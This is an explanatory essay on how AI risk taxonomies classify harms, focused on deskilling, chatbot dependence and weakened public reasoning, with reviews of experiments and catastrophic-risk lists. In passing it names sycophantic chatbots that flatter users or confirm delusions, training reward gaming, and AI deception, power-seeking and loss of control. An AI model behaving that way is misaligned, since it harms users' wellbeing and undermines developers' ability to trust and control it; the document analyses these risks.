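# How AI risks are classified, and which harms the classifications leave out

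## What a classification of AI risks does

A risk taxonomy sorts possible harms, or their causes, into named categories. Researchers, governments and companies have written dozens of them for artificial intelligence (AI), with headings such as misuse, misalignment, job loss and privacy. Some are a page of definitions in an academic paper, while others are part of laws or company policies, where a risk's category can determine whether anyone has to test for it.

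The most basic use of a classification of AI risks is to give people a shared vocabulary. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database that a team at MIT compiled from 65 earlier taxonomies, found that authors often use the same word, such as "privacy", for different things. "Systemic risk" has the same problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, uses the phrase for risks that come from the wide use of AI across society, while the European Union's AI Act uses it for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. Two officials can therefore agree that systemic risk is urgent while thinking of different problems.

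A taxonomy also works as a checklist. Slattery and colleagues expect auditors to design tests and policymakers to write standards based on theirs. Someone testing a new chatbot works down the list, and a harm that isn't listed gets attention only if somebody happens to think of it.

Money and law tend to follow the categories in a classification. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) borrow from the political scientist Deborah Stone the idea that defining a problem is a political act, because the definition steers attention. They suggest that AI companies may prioritize the risks that regulation covers, because they have to obey the law. Companies may also prefer risks that show up plainly in text or images, because it is easier to collect examples of these and build tests around them. In their account, academic researchers then follow the companies, which have most of the computing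 power and much of the talent. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and they admit that it rests heavily on their own perception.

### Hazard, risk and harm

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out that writers on AI often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably. But the words have distinct meanings in the fields they come from. In their glossary, Bengio and colleagues define a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm, and a risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. The harm is the injury or loss itself.

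Suppose a hospital gives its doctors software that marks suspicious tissue on a screen. If the doctors get into the habit of waiting for the mark, that habit is a hazard. The risk is the chance that they miss tumours when the software is down, weighted by how bad a missed tumour is. The harm is a patient's cancer going undetected.

Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues (2026), in *ASTRA*, a risk framework for India, write the same idea as a product:

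risk = likelihood × severity

They add that for AI the likelihood is often unknowable. Insurers have long records of road accidents, but nobody has the equivalent for AI failures. They argue that people can and must still assess severity.

That advice is sensible, but it can lead people to underrate or overlook milder, more common harms. Suppose one harm has a likelihood of 0.5 and a severity of 10, while another has a likelihood of 0.001 and a severity of 5,000. Multiplying likelihood by severity gives 5 for both. Anyone who ranks by severity alone will still put the rare harm far ahead, and anyone who ignores harms below a severity of 1,000 will never consider the common one.

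### Ways of sorting

Slattery and colleagues sort risks by cause in one of their two schemes. For each risk, they record whether a human or an AI system caused it, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it arose before or after the system's release. A chatbot that agrees with a user's delusion would be classified as an unintentional risk caused by an AI system after release.

Harms can also be sorted by victim. Khan and Prithula (2026) classify both victims and harms in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, and add attributes such as duration and whether the harm is reversible. Reversibility matters a good deal when the harm is a lost skill, because the skill might come back with practice.

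A taxonomy by domain groups risks by subject area. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 scientists that the United Nations General Assembly established, divided its first report into seven domains, including the economy, security, and human rights and democracy. The report covers dependence on chatbot companions under "cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety", and the public's ability to tell true from false under human rights, information and democracy. A reader who wants to know how AI may affect people's judgment therefore needs both chapters.

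Lawmakers and companies often sort AI risks by severity threshold. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, the EU's AI Act divides AI systems into four tiers: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. AI companies publish frontier safety frameworks, policies that typically commit them to safety measures if a model reaches a threshold they set in advance.

These principles are hard to combine in one taxonomy. Slattery and colleagues tried to merge the older taxonomies, but broad causes such as "diffusion of responsibility" did not fit in the same list as specific ones such as "noisy training data", so they built two schemes instead.

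*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) describes a 2023 scheme by Weidinger and colleagues that sorts risks into three layers: the system's technical capability, its interaction with people, and its effect on wider society. This scheme bears directly on harms to users' minds. A tester who examines a model with no users present is working only in the capability layer, so they can't detect a harm such as a doctor's fading skill.

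### Four common headings

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals that conflict with those of its developers, users or society. A standard example is a system that learns to score well in training without doing the task its designers intended.

Economic disruption covers lost jobs, lower wages, worse work and sudden changes in the skills employers pay for. Many authors also include the widening gap between people who own AI systems and everyone else.

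The heading "geopolitics" covers risks from rivalry between states and from their unequal control of AI. A government that fears falling behind may tolerate the release of unsafe systems. A country without its own chips and models depends on the few countries that have them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%.

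Governance risk is the risk that laws, regulators and oversight bodies fail to keep up with AI. It differs from the other risks in the group because weak governance mostly hurts people by failing to prevent other harms.

### Cognitive and psychological effects

Using AI can also change the user. Cognitive effects concern reasoning, memory, skill and persistence with hard problems. Psychological effects include dependence, delusion and distress. Chalkidis and Søgaard make roughly this distinction when they separate deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice, from addiction. Bengio and colleagues put both kinds of effect under human autonomy, the capacity to form one's own judgments and goals and act on them, but discuss "decision-making competence" separately from "self-regulation and wellbeing".

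The distinction is worth keeping because researchers have to look for the two effects differently. To find a loss of skill, they can take the tool away and measure how well the person performs. To find dependence, they need to know something about the person's life. Chalkidis and Søgaard use a definition of addiction in which someone repeatedly fails to control a behaviour and continues despite serious consequences, and a test score can't show whether that is happening. Researchers also have no clinical category to use, because neither of the two standard diagnostic manuals, the ICD and the DSM, includes addiction to AI.

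Scholars disagree about whether cognitive effects are harms at all. Cognitive offloading, which means handing a mental task to a tool or another person, is often harmless. An adult who already knows arithmetic loses little by using a calculator. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers go further, arguing in their "extended mind" view that a tool someone reliably uses becomes part of that person's cognitive system. If they are right, testing people without their tools is a little like testing them with part of that system missing. On the other side, Chalkidis and Søgaard cite Ferdman, who argues that society should protect certain core human capacities, including the capacity to know things and to create.

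AI systems make mistakes, and users do not reliably catch them. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants that Bengio and colleagues report, people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. If the tools were always available and always right, unaided skill would matter mainly to people who value it for its own sake. As it is, even someone who accepts the extended mind has a practical reason to count lost skill as a harm, or at least as a hazard.

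### Three test harms

Three example harms make it possible to compare very different taxonomies.

**Harm A** is a decline in the unaided skill of a doctor who works with AI. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of working with it. In a case like this, the doctor keeps the job, and patients may do better while the software runs.

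**Harm B** occurs when a user becomes dependent on a chatbot or a chatbot confirms a user's delusion. The suspected cause is usually sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or of the user's interests. Researchers don't yet know how often chatbots cause such conditions. In February 2026 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues found no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health problem, though they thought it might amplify delusions in people who were already vulnerable. In July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, wrote of "documented cases of serious harm including death". The two statements are compatible, because a case report can show that a chatbot encouraged someone's delusion but not that the person would otherwise have stayed well.

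**Harm C** is a population that reasons and deliberates less well. It includes what the panel calls "epistemic erosion", the gradual loss of a society's ability to tell truth from falsehood, but also a decline in people's ability to weigh arguments and change their minds. The harm might come from millions of small losses like the doctor's, or from a flood of false content, and it could happen without badly injuring any one person. It is also by far the most conjectural of the three harms. The panel calls the path from individual use to society-wide outcomes "poorly understood", and Bengio and colleagues consider it highly speculative that individual effects could build up into broader social ones.

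None of these harms fits neatly under the four common headings. In harm A, the software did what the hospital bought it to do, so nothing was misaligned, and there is no economic loss while the doctor still has work. Whether harm B counts as misalignment depends on how broadly one defines the term. Bengio and colleagues include conflict with the values of users or of society, so a flattering chatbot qualifies under their definition. It probably doesn't qualify under a narrower definition that requires the system to pursue a goal of its own. Harm C would make governance worse, since voters and officials who reason badly will write bad rules, but people normally use the governance heading for gaps in the rules on AI. Harm C belongs under geopolitics only if one state inflicts it on another.

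### Four meanings of "left out"

Critics who complain that a taxonomy leaves out a harm can mean four different things, and each calls for a different repair.

A classification may have no entry for a harm. Aggarwal and colleagues say, for example, that Western taxonomies omit caste bias. Adding an entry fixes this, but someone who knows about the harm has to read the list first.

A classification may also include a harm only as part of a larger category. Slattery and colleagues mention people "becoming cognitively enfeebled" at the end of their description of a category on lost agency and autonomy, which also covers the delegation of key decisions to AI. The number of risks in that category therefore doesn't show how many concern skill. The larger category can also suggest the wrong remedy. An official who files harm C under misinformation will naturally turn to fact-checking, which does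 little for people who have their facts right but no longer argue well from them.

Researchers may not measure a harm even after a classification has named it. Chalkidis and Søgaard ran a keyword search over the titles and abstracts of some 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025. More than 2,000 concerned AI safety. Ten of these dealt with cognitive or mental health, including two about addiction and none about deskilling. The MIT team had listed overreliance as a category the year before, so the gap was not due to the lack of a name. The count understates the existing research, because psychologists and doctors mostly publish elsewhere, and Chalkidis and Søgaard cite a fair amount of their work. But the people who build and test AI models read the papers from the conferences in the search. Chalkidis and Søgaard offer a practical explanation for the gap: an abusive sentence is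 visible in a single reply, while dependence may only show across many conversations.

Finally, authors may exclude a harm deliberately by limiting their scope. This is easy to defend when someone else covers that harm. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping topics such as bias, privacy and copyright, and pointed to the UN panel as a body that would consider the broader concerns. But the General Assembly resolution confines the panel to non-military matters.

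Aggarwal and colleagues are the most explicit about excluding the harms at issue here. They set aside "cognitive atrophy", "digital addiction" and disruption of the labour market as ill-defined problems that technical work alone cannot solve, although they rank them among the most existential threats from AI. Their framework includes a risk only if a new version of the AI could conceivably mitigate it. They apply this rule generously elsewhere. Malicious deepfakes count, even though a person makes them, because better safeguards in the model might have stopped that person.

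Dependence seems to pass the same test, so by the letter of their own rule, Aggarwal and colleagues should have included digital addiction. A new version of a chatbot could flatter people less or encourage them to log off. Chalkidis and Søgaard propose changes of this kind, and in a few toy examples they instructed DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to ask the user questions so that the user had to think about the task. Those examples don't establish that the change would preserve anyone's skill or reduce anyone's attachment, but the rule requires only that technical means could conceivably mitigate a harm, not that they could solve it alone.

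## Experiments on reasoning and skill after using AI

Omitting lost skill and weaker reasoning from a risk taxonomy matters only if AI use causes them. Researchers can test this by taking the AI away and comparing its users with people who never had it. In many of these experiments the AI users do worse, particularly if they had been using it to get answers. It is much less clear whether the loss lasts, and nobody has yet measured a decline in how well a whole population reasons.

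### Fractions and reading comprehension

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first, everyone worked through 15 fraction problems, and people in the AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given the model each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and immediately get the right answer. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and both groups did the same three final problems alone. Participants could skip any problem. Since wrong answers carried no penalty and pay did not depend on the score, Liu and colleagues treat a skip as a sign that someone had stopped trying.

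The AI group solved 57% of the final problems, while the control group solved 74%. The AI group also skipped more problems, 20% compared with 11%.

The gap of 17 percentage points between the two groups probably overstates the effect of using AI. To remove people who could not do basic fractions, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could meet this requirement by copying the AI's answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. People who struggle with fractions were therefore probably removed from the control group but kept in the AI group.

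The researchers fixed this in a second trial with 667 people by screening everyone on three easy problems before the AI appeared. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples and removed it when the AI was removed, in case losing part of the screen was itself distracting. This time they excluded about 12% of each group. AI users solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%. That difference would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.019), but it is about a third the size of the original one. The difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, was not statistically significant. This is the better trial, and it is evidence of a small loss of performance, but it gives little support to the claim in the paper's title that AI reduces persistence.

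A final trial used reading questions like those on the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The AI group had GPT-5 for five questions, then answered three without it. They got 76% of those three right, compared with 89% for the control group. They also skipped more questions (8% against 1%), and this time the difference was significant. This was the smallest of the trials, with 168 people in the final analysis, but it provides some evidence that the effect on persistence is real.

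How people used the AI seems to matter. In the larger fractions trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Another 27% said they had asked for hints or clarification, and they solved 76%, about the same as the control group. People chose for themselves how to use the AI, so these results don't show that hints are harmless, and Liu and colleagues warn that the pattern may not be causal. The remaining 12% said they had not used the AI at all, and they solved 89%, well above the control group, although both had worked without AI. Unless that difference is due to chance, it must come from the kind of person who chooses not to use the AI. The kind of person who asks for hints could likewise explain the 76%.

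It is also unclear what the AI users lost. Liu and colleagues suggest that after watching an AI finish a task in seconds, people start to see ordinary effort as excessive, and that people who never work alone don't find out what they are capable of. But a difference in practice probably explains much of the fractions result. The control group had just done 11 or 12 practice problems, while many AI users had just read 11 or 12 answers. If so, the AI users missed a practice session rather than losing a skill. Practice explains the reading result less well, because five questions are unlikely to teach an adult much about reading.

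Participants did the final problems right after losing access to the AI, in a session of about 15 minutes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the effect would last for hours or days.

### Students and programmers

Bastani and colleagues (2025) had already found a similar pattern among about 1,000 students in Turkish high schools. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised students' scores on practice problems in mathematics by 48% but lowered their scores on a later exam without AI by 17%, according to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026). Bastani and colleagues also tried a tutor that guided students through the work. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that this version largely removed the harm. Because the researchers controlled which tool each student got, their experiment is stronger evidence that design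 matters than the split between hints and answers in the fractions trial.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in a study from the AI company Anthropic, asked 52 programmers to work with a software library they did not know. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz about the library afterwards, compared with 66% for those without it. The AI group was only slightly faster, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The largest gap in scores was on debugging questions, which test the skill a programmer most needs to check AI-written code.

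These programmers failed to learn something new, rather than forgetting what they already knew. Ke and colleagues (2026), writing about medical education, call this "never-skilling". A taxonomy that lists only deskilling would miss it, though it is probably the bigger worry for students and trainees.

Other experiments have found no harm, or a benefit. Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave some of 211 college students an AI assistant for a study task, then tested everyone under supervision without it. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), the students who had used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile, and most of the gain remained a week later. Students who had asked the assistant to explain concepts gained most, while those who had it write text for them lost their advantage when they could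 no longer use it. In an experiment with 117 people, Fan and colleagues (2025) found that ChatGPT improved essays but made no detectable difference to what the writers learned.

In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants worked out the root cause of a problem, some with AI and some without, and then all answered questions about it without AI. Having used AI modestly improved the answers of less educated participants and did not worsen those of more educated ones. Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that Harvard physics students learned more in less time from a purpose-built AI tutor than from an active-learning class.

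The broadest review of this research is AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), which Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University published in November. They judged that 52 of the 1,686 papers on AI and education in their repository offered strong evidence of cause and effect, and 42 of those concerned tools for students. AI tended to help learning more when students used it to understand material than when they used it to produce work, though neither use helped consistently. Several well-designed tutoring tools did no better than ordinary online exercises or printed material. Students often enjoyed working with AI even when they learned nothing extra from it.

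Walker and colleagues drew mainly on preprints, and much of the work on student tools comes from universities rather than schools. Still, a filter that keeps about 3% of the literature seems justified, because anyone who simply counts favourable papers will conclude that there is no cognitive harm to classify. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of 39 studies that each pooled earlier research on AI in education. All 39 favoured AI, and the auditors found serious flaws in them.

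A simpler way to overlook the harm is to test people only while they have the tool. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), players with AI help finished a board game holding 27 of 64 discs on average, against 22 for players without it, but they had no reliable advantage when they later played without it. Among the assisted players, those who did best with the AI tended to do worse without it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar result for logic puzzles, where scores with AI overestimated how well people would do on their own afterwards. In both cases, an employer or school that looks at finished work would see an improvement.

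### Months and years

Experiments that last longer than a week or so are rare. Barcaui (2025) had 120 Brazilian undergraduates study either with an unrestricted chatbot or in the traditional way, and gave them a surprise test 45 days later. The chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower. Rani and colleagues (2026) followed people who checked claims with AI over several weeks. Participants' accuracy on new items just after using the AI declined over that period, but the study had no comparison group without AI, so boredom might explain the decline.

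To study longer periods, researchers have to rely on records of what students did outside experiments. Rismanchian and colleagues used ten years of data from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They could not see who used AI, so they compared two kinds of problem. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot in seconds, but a graph problem on ALEKS requires reading a plot and moving parts of it on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 27% for college students and 31% for high-school students, but did not detectably change for fifth-graders. On a placement test that runs on the same platform, students also sped up on word problems, but only when they were unsupervised, so they had probably not just become quicker at mathematics.

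On supervised questions, the odds of solving a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems over the same period. A fall of that size would lower a student's chance of getting a question right from 60% to about 53%. The estimate is based on 6,698 answers and is imprecise, with a plausible range from 2% to 44%. On unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, as one would expect if students were getting the answers from AI. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which sells ALEKS, but the contrast between supervised and unsupervised tests is still hard to explain unless students were using AI.

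*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) found much larger losses among 26,811 secondary students in one Chinese county. The study compared how students' results changed after they began using AI with how results changed among students who never used it. After six months, homework scores had risen by 18% and homework took 45 minutes instead of 64, but scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Losses on the high-stakes entrance exams built up more slowly, reaching 18% for college entrance and 24% for high-school entrance after about two years. If these results are right, experiments that last an hour or a week understate the damage.

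There are reasons to doubt the size of these numbers. A 20% fall was 1.4 standard deviations, which would take an average student to about the 8th percentile. Strömberg and colleagues explain that averaging over seven to nine subjects narrows the spread of scores, and that the effect is about half as large by the more usual measure, but still very large. Students chose whether to use AI and reported their own starting dates. A teenager who is losing interest in school may start using AI and start failing exams at about the same time, and the method can't fully separate the effect of AI from the loss of interest. The two-year figures also come from unusually early adopters, since few students in the county used AI before 2024. The loss from five months of use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% by June 2025, perhaps because students or teachers were adapting.

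The short experiments show that using AI for answers can make people perform worse without it soon afterwards on the tasks they have just been doing. The school data suggest that many students are probably also learning less over months or years. But these students lack particular knowledge, such as how to solve a rate problem. Nobody has shown that their general ability to reason has declined, or that they couldn't catch up if they stopped using AI.

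Harm C, a population that reasons and deliberates less well, is further still from what experiments have tested. The closest experiments concern people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. DeVerna and colleagues (2024) found that flawed fact-checking advice from a language model can make people worse at judging headlines while they have the advice. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) reports a test in three countries of whether help with fact-checking teaches people to judge claims by themselves. A week later, no form of help had left a lasting improvement, and people who had used a chatbot may have got slightly worse. This result weighs against the hope that chatbots would train people to judge evidence better, but it is far from showing that a society is losing that ability.

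### Doctors who work with AI

Harm A is different because the doctor already has the skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is the study that Bengio and colleagues cited for it. It covers 19 doctors at four centres in Poland, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspected polyps on the screen. A trial at the centres switched the software on or off according to the date, so the doctors kept doing some examinations without it. The researchers compared those examinations with ones from the three months before the software was introduced.

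Before they began using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The detection rate fell by six percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 points. People often quote this as 6%, but the relative fall was about 21%.

But other things changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take patients off their waiting lists. They went from 795 examinations in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting each patient, which might have shown whether they were rushing. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start also saw the largest falls, which tends to happen after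 an unusually good spell, with or without AI.

With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had it. The difference is not statistically significant, but if it is real, it needs explaining. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI may have looked good in earlier trials partly because the doctors in the comparison group had lost skill. But a loss of unaided skill doesn't easily explain why doctors would do worse with the software than they used to do without it. They may have searched less carefully in every examination, since an earlier experiment found that doctors moved their eyes less when they used such software. A change in patients or workload could equally have lowered detection rates both with and without the software after it was introduced.

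A newer trial, by contrast, found no significant loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of patients before using the software and 27.2% after giving it up, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the software. They kept no significant part of that gain once it was removed, but they did not end up worse than they started.

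The two studies don't flatly contradict each other. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors stop using the software. The experienced Norwegians may also never have relied on it, since it did not change their results while they had it. The trial is also too imprecise to rule out a real loss, since its data are consistent with a fall to about 23% for the experienced doctors.

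In a three-year study, Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' unaided detection did not decline after the software was introduced. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a "reassuring signal", though doctors may have been improving for other reasons over the three years. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Harm A therefore belongs in a taxonomy as a plausible risk that needs investigation, not as an established effect.

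### Surveys and brain recordings

Some of the best-known findings in this area are among the weakest. Gerlich (2025) used a survey to link AI use to cognitive offloading and poorer critical thinking. Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed knowledge workers, who reported putting less mental effort into tasks when they used AI. Liu and colleagues note that evidence of this kind is largely correlational. People who dislike hard thinking may use AI more, and people do not always judge their own effort accurately.

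Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded brain activity with scalp electrodes (EEG) while a small group of people wrote essays. Those who used ChatGPT had trouble recalling their own arguments and showed weaker connectivity between brain regions as they wrote. The recall problem is worth following up. The weaker connectivity mostly suggests that people do less of the work when a machine does it for them, and is not evidence of lasting change to the brain.

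### The extended-mind objection

The extended-mind view of Clark and Chalmers implies that nearly all of these experiments measure the wrong thing. Their best-known example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps what he needs to know in a notebook. They argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people. If he did badly on a test without it, nobody would conclude that notebooks damage memory.

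The objection has some historical support. In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) point out that people have always handed mental work to tools, from writing and numeracy to computers, and that this has often reorganised mental labour rather than caused it to decline.

But Otto wrote the notebook himself, and it counts as his memory partly because he trusts it without checking. A chatbot's answers come from somewhere else and are sometimes wrong, so trusting them without checking is overreliance. A chatbot therefore becomes more dangerous the more its user trusts it the way Otto trusts his notebook.

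Gutoreva and colleagues broadly accept the extended-mind view but think AI differs from earlier tools. A calculator's user still decides what to calculate and whether the result makes sense. A chatbot can compare the options, weigh the evidence and recommend what to do, so it can take over the judgment people would need to supervise it. The programmers who struggled with debugging are a small example of this.

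The objection is also weaker for children than for adults, because a child who uses a tool to avoid learning a skill has no skill for the tool to extend. Liu and colleagues concede that a machine can do fractions, but point out that a child who never masters them will be unable to learn algebra.

The objection is right that it is fair to measure how people perform with the tool. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with the software, which benefited their patients. If a hospital can keep the software running and its doctors still catch the software's mistakes, a modest loss of unaided skill might be acceptable.

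Gutoreva and colleagues conclude that the danger is "unstructured delegation" and not deskilling as such. The Chinese data fit this fairly well. About 80% of the AI users in the data did their homework so fast, and scored so well on it, that they were probably having the AI do it. AI users who spent as long on their homework as non-users got about the same exam results as them.

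## Lists of catastrophic risks, from enfeeblement to gradual disempowerment

Experiments on students and doctors measure what individuals lose. Some writers on catastrophic risk fear a similar loss for humanity as a whole, in which people hand over so much to AI that they can no longer run their own affairs. They call this enfeeblement. In 2022 two researchers gave it its own entry in a list of eight hazards. A year later they published a new list with a colleague, which covered enfeeblement in only one paragraph of a passage on automation.

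### Accident, misuse and structure

In 2019, people who wrote about AI risk mostly sorted it into misuse and accidents. In misuse, someone uses AI to do harm, for example by making a deepfake to disrupt an election. In an accident, the AI does something nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories cover only the last step before the harm, when someone misuses the system or the system fails.

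Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is the First World War. According to one prominent interpretation, Europe's railways ran on interlocking timetables, so a country had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. That put pressure on governments that mostly wanted to defend themselves. Historians still argue about how much this mattered, but if this interpretation is right, the railways helped cause the war even though they worked as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call this kind of risk structural, because the technology causes harm by changing the situation in which people make decisions.

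They identify a structural risk by asking whether the danger would stay about the same if one person behaved differently. The deepfake doesn't meet this test, because stopping the person who makes it prevents the harm. They compare a structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

Harm C, a population that reasons and deliberates less well, can easily be structural. If millions of people let accurate assistants weigh political arguments for them, nobody has misused anything and nothing has malfunctioned. If one person went back to reading the arguments, it would make no difference to the rest. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not mention this harm. Their examples are nuclear deterrence, conflict in cyberspace, monopolies, job loss and the erosion of privacy.

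The category is also extremely broad and includes many accidents. The Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors, so the accident had a structural cause. A category this broad helps explain a harm after somebody has noticed it, but it won't lead anyone to look for lost judgment in particular.

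### Two hazards out of eight

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) is a guide for researchers who want to know whether their work reduces existential risk, or "x-risk", a risk that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. It lists eight hazards, including weapons, deception and power-seeking by AI systems, the permanent entrenchment of one group's values, enfeeblement, and "eroded epistemics".

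In the enfeeblement scenario, more and more work becomes faster and cheaper to do with AI, and organisations give up control to AI systems to keep up. People become economically irrelevant and have little reason to learn anything. They lose know-how until humanity depends completely on machines, as in the animated film *WALL-E*. Eroded epistemics means that people become less rational because of a flood of misinformation or because AI systems are very good at manipulating them.

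Harm C covers both enfeeblement and eroded epistemics, but listing them separately makes sense because better detection of fakes helps only against eroded epistemics. The definition of enfeeblement refers to know-how lost through delegation, so it covers people who read accurate answers but have stopped weighing arguments for themselves. The longer explanation in the appendix fits these people less well, because it describes people who stop learning after they lose their economic role. It also fits the doctor in harm A less well, since the doctor loses skill but keeps the job.

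Hendrycks and Mazeika also supply a reason to care about enfeeblement that doesn't depend on its ever becoming a catastrophe. They write risk as

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability ÷ ability to cope

where the multiplication signs stand for interaction and are not meant as exact arithmetic. They use the last term to explain why losing control of a powerful AI would be so bad: humanity's ability to cope might be zero, and the risk would then have no limit. But a people that has lost its know-how also copes less well with everything else. If its ability to cope fell by half, every other risk on the list would, very roughly, double.

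### Where enfeeblement went

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, wrote for a wider audience and used four classes:

- **Malicious use:** people deliberately use AI to cause large-scale harm.
- **AI race:** competition pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe systems or to cede control to them.
- **Organisational risks:** accidents happen at the organisations that build and run AI, for example because of a poor safety culture.
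- **Rogue AIs:** people lose control of systems more intelligent than they are.

Enfeeblement is now classified under the AI race, in the discussion of competition between companies. It appears under the subheading "Automated Economy", after mass unemployment and the automation of AI research. In a short fictional story later in the chapter, people who spend their time with AI companions lose social skills and the ability to cooperate. The loss of a shared reality is now covered in the chapter on malicious use, under "Persuasive AIs".

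Moving enfeeblement under the AI race is reasonable. The four classes are causes and enfeeblement is an outcome, so it couldn't be a class of its own. A race is also a plausible cause of it, since a company that keeps slower human staff may lose to one that doesn't. But people can also lose judgment without any competitive pressure, as when a pensioner lets a chatbot decide how to vote.

Hendrycks and colleagues list damage to public reasoning under malicious use, which is a stranger choice, because one of their own examples involves no malice. In it, fact-checking AIs work as intended, but the public comes to depend on them entirely to decide what is true. This reduces people's autonomy and leaves them exposed if the systems fail. The paper treats Harm B similarly. It mentions people who pay for chatbot lovers and friends, and a suicide that some attributed partly to conversations with a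 chatbot, but it presents this dependence mainly as a way for a powerful group to exploit users' trust.

The placement also affects the remedies. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest countering malicious use with biosecurity, restricted access to dangerous models, better detection of misuse and legal liability for developers. They suggest countering a race with safety regulation, international coordination, public control of general-purpose AI and human oversight of important decisions. Several of these might slow the handover to machines, but they wouldn't keep people practised in the work they hand over, and human oversight depends on people still having the skills.

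A later list, in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), also traces lost autonomy to job loss. Its entry for "gradual loss of control" describes an unintentional risk caused by many AI systems together. In the pathway it gives, AI displaces workers, who then can't afford to live. The pathway leaves out people who keep their jobs but stop thinking for themselves.

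### Amodei's class of indirect effects

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Quartz summarised its five classes of risk as autonomy, misuse by individuals (particularly in biology), misuse by states, economic disruption, and indirect effects. The last class covers cultural, psychological and social changes that happen faster than people can form norms about them.

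According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei's leftover class covers "unknown unknowns", such as a great increase in the human lifespan or large numbers of people with "AI psychosis". It also includes unhealthy relationships with AI and the loss of human purpose, so harm B clearly fits here, which is an improvement on 2023. But longer lives and mass delusion have little in common except that they don't belong in the other four classes, and no single test or remedy could suit both. Testers therefore can't do much with a leftover class, even though its author has thought about the harms in it.

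Amodei also discusses these effects as something to expect once society has built its defences against the other risks. *The Adolescence is Already Here*, a reply to the essay, disagrees about the timing and argues that today's models are already subtly changing how people think, decide and relate to one another. It acknowledges that this claim rests on observation rather than measurement. The school data and the experiments on lost skill give the claim some support as it applies to learning, but there is much less evidence about how people make decisions.

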